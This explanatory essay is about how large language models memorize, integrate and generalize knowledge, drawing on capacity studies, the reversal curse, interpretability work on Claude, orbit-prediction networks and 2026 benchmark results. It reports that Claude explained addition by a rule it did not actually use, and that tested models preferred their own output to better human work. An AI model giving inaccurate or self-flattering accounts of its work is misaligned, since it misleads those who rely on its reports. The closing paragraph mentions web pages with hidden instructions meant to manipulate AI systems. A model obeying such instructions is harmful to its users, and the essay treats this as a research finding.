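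Morris and colleagues trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of this kind. The networks memorized small datasets completely, but on larger ones they stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can store about 5,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the test with a different family of small networks and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter, though capacity still grew roughly in line with the number of parameters.

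At 3.6 bits each, the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model would hold about 180 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion tokens of training text, this is about a tenth of a bit per token. The estimate extrapolates from small networks to one 20,000 times larger. The average also obscures large differences between texts, because the training data may include popular song lyrics thousands of times and most web pages once. Still, the estimate suggests that an LLM keeps very little of the exact wording of a typical page.

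The researchers then switched to real web text, where learning general patterns helps. To separate memorization from generalization, they counted only the compression beyond what a reference model trained on much more text provided. As they added text, memorization measured this way rose at first, then fell as the networks began to generalize. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the data approached a network's capacity and improved quickly beyond it. One possible explanation is that a network with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common.

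If that is right, training on more text can push a model of fixed size towards integration. The trade-off between Moulton's two measures then applies much more to the text a model retains than to the text it is trained on. But better predictions on unseen text could come from thousands of small regularities, such as which words tend to follow "according to", rather than from one coherent internal model.

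Morris and colleagues also showed that reproducing a passage doesn't prove a model memorized it. They gave their networks the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages. Networks trained on very little text could complete every training passage word for word. Networks trained on a lot of text still completed some, but they completed passages that weren't in their training data at almost the same rate.

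### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can store a fact and still miss its most obvious consequence. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the models were given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than random words. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem with real people. It answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when it was given the parent and had to name the celebrity.

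Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order. Changing the training method helps more than adding text. They trained models on each passage twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

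*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learned by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learned by filling in gaps in a passage. On one reversed task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. Models that cover the same facts can therefore integrate them very differently because their training differed. This is a good reason to treat coverage and integration as two axes rather than one spectrum.

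The problem is in what the model's parameters retain from training. Berglund and colleagues noted that the model can deduce the reverse if the statement about Barrington is in the prompt.

### Right answers without the rule

Beckmann and Queloz's example of Claude adding 36 and 59 comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which researchers at Anthropic traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model combined an estimate with tricks for the last digits, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the digit-and-carry rule. It had learned how people explain addition and had learned a way to add, without connecting the two.

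A mechanism can evidently be useful in many contexts without being a general rule. The mechanism for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Willison highlighted another result from the same study, that the model used similar internal circuits when given the same prompt in three languages.

Planetary orbits are a more extreme case of accurate prediction without the rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems that weren't in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

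Newton explained such orbits with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance between them, $r$:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the network had found this law, a little extra training should have enabled it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

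They also tested three leading LLMs of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most results were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the models' training data, but this coverage wasn't enough for them to recognize that the law applied when the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The test was small, however, and newer models may well do better.

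The study also complicates the earlier Othello result, in which a network trained only on moves had learned to represent the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They seemed to represent about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. This partial representation was still useful. With some extra training, a network that had first learned to predict moves could tell which color had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network that started from scratch.

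*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the orbit result depended heavily on the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

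| Positions the network could see | How well a probe could read the force ($R^2$) | How well a probe could read the shape of the orbit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. With only two positions, it couldn't do this well and computed the force instead. The network with the long history also predicted more accurately far ahead, so training for prediction alone did little to favor learning Newton's law.

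This exposes an ambiguity in Moulton's idea of integration. Kepler's ellipses unify a huge number of observations too, but they don't describe the force on a planet. A network can integrate its data into a model that suits its training task but is of little use for others.

### One concept, several tasks

The orbit and Othello networks were small, and each was trained for a single task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether Claude, a general-purpose LLM, uses the same piece of knowledge in different tasks. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call these patterns together the J-space. They could then replace one pattern with another and leave everything else unchanged.

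In one experiment, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer, Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" was active partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

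The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports the same kind of swap on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as intended in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than the answer did, which makes it unlikely that the swap worked just by inserting the new answer along with the concept.

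Another experiment comes close to measuring integration directly. The researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If it had kept a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, the same edit couldn't have changed all four answers.

Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts whose patterns were only weakly active before the swap. Claude may process small numbers in some other way, or the method may have missed the patterns Claude uses for them. A low score therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is fragmented.

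Sharing a concept between tasks also turned out to be different from generalizing. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Writing new Spanish sentences is generalization by any ordinary standard, yet it didn't depend on the concept that the other tasks shared.

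Removing the most active J-space patterns also impaired some tasks much more than others. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and summarizing and translating got much worse, but Claude classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Claude therefore seems to have at least two kinds of integrated knowledge: concepts that many tasks can use, and practiced skills that work well without those concepts.

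### Are the systems of late 2026 still between a search engine and a person?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has helped to solve problems that had long been open. The most famous result from OpenAI's systems is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies seeing it.

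A search engine could not have returned the proof, wherever its method came from, because nobody had published it. The work also does not look much like one person's. If all the agents worked throughout, they did about 100 years of continuous work in total.

Results differed on everyday research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But scores are rising quickly. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported 65% for the leading models, including Fable 5.2's predecessor, in *We tried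 to automate Epoch*.

Part of the contrast probably comes from how easily the models can check their work. A computer can verify a proof, so thousands of agents can try unpromising ideas and throw away the failures. But no program can determine whether a research plan is original or which of six findings matters most. A model biased toward its own first draft will do badly on those tasks, even if it has integrated the subject well enough to do better.

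"Between a search engine and a person" still describes these systems if it means that they have read far more than any person and sometimes connect what they have read less well than a good colleague would. It is wrong as a claim about the limits of integration, because in parts of mathematics they can now produce proofs that had eluded experts for decades. Where a model falls between the two also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics, but behind it in software engineering.

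### What changes when a model can search the web?

OpenAI also advertises Astra's ability to do research online. A model that can search can use facts it hasn't stored, so its coverage now extends beyond what its parameters retain from training to everything in the search engine's index, including pages written after training ended. Because the system contains a search engine, its coverage no longer has to fall between a search engine's and a person's.

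Search can also make up for some failures of integration. A model that can't recall who directed *A Journey Through Time* could find a page about Daphne Barrington and read the answer there, because the reversal curse doesn't apply to text in the prompt. But looking something up doesn't change the model's parameters, so unless someone saves the result, the model will have to find the page again next time.

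The model also has to choose when to search and what to search for. Choosing when takes some of the self-knowledge that the reader at The Motte called reflectivity, since a model that is confident in a wrong birthday has no reason to check it. Choosing what to search for can be harder. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was easy to look up once someone had thought of it, but a person who searched only for Raynaud's syndrome would have found papers that didn't mention fish oil. A model that had learned from the papers on both subjects in training might make the connection without a search.

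Finally, some web pages contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI systems. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude search results containing such instructions, the patterns for "injection" and "fake" became active in its J-space. A search engine can return a page like this without checking whether its contents make sense, but a model that acts on what it reads needs enough integrated knowledge to recognize the manipulation.
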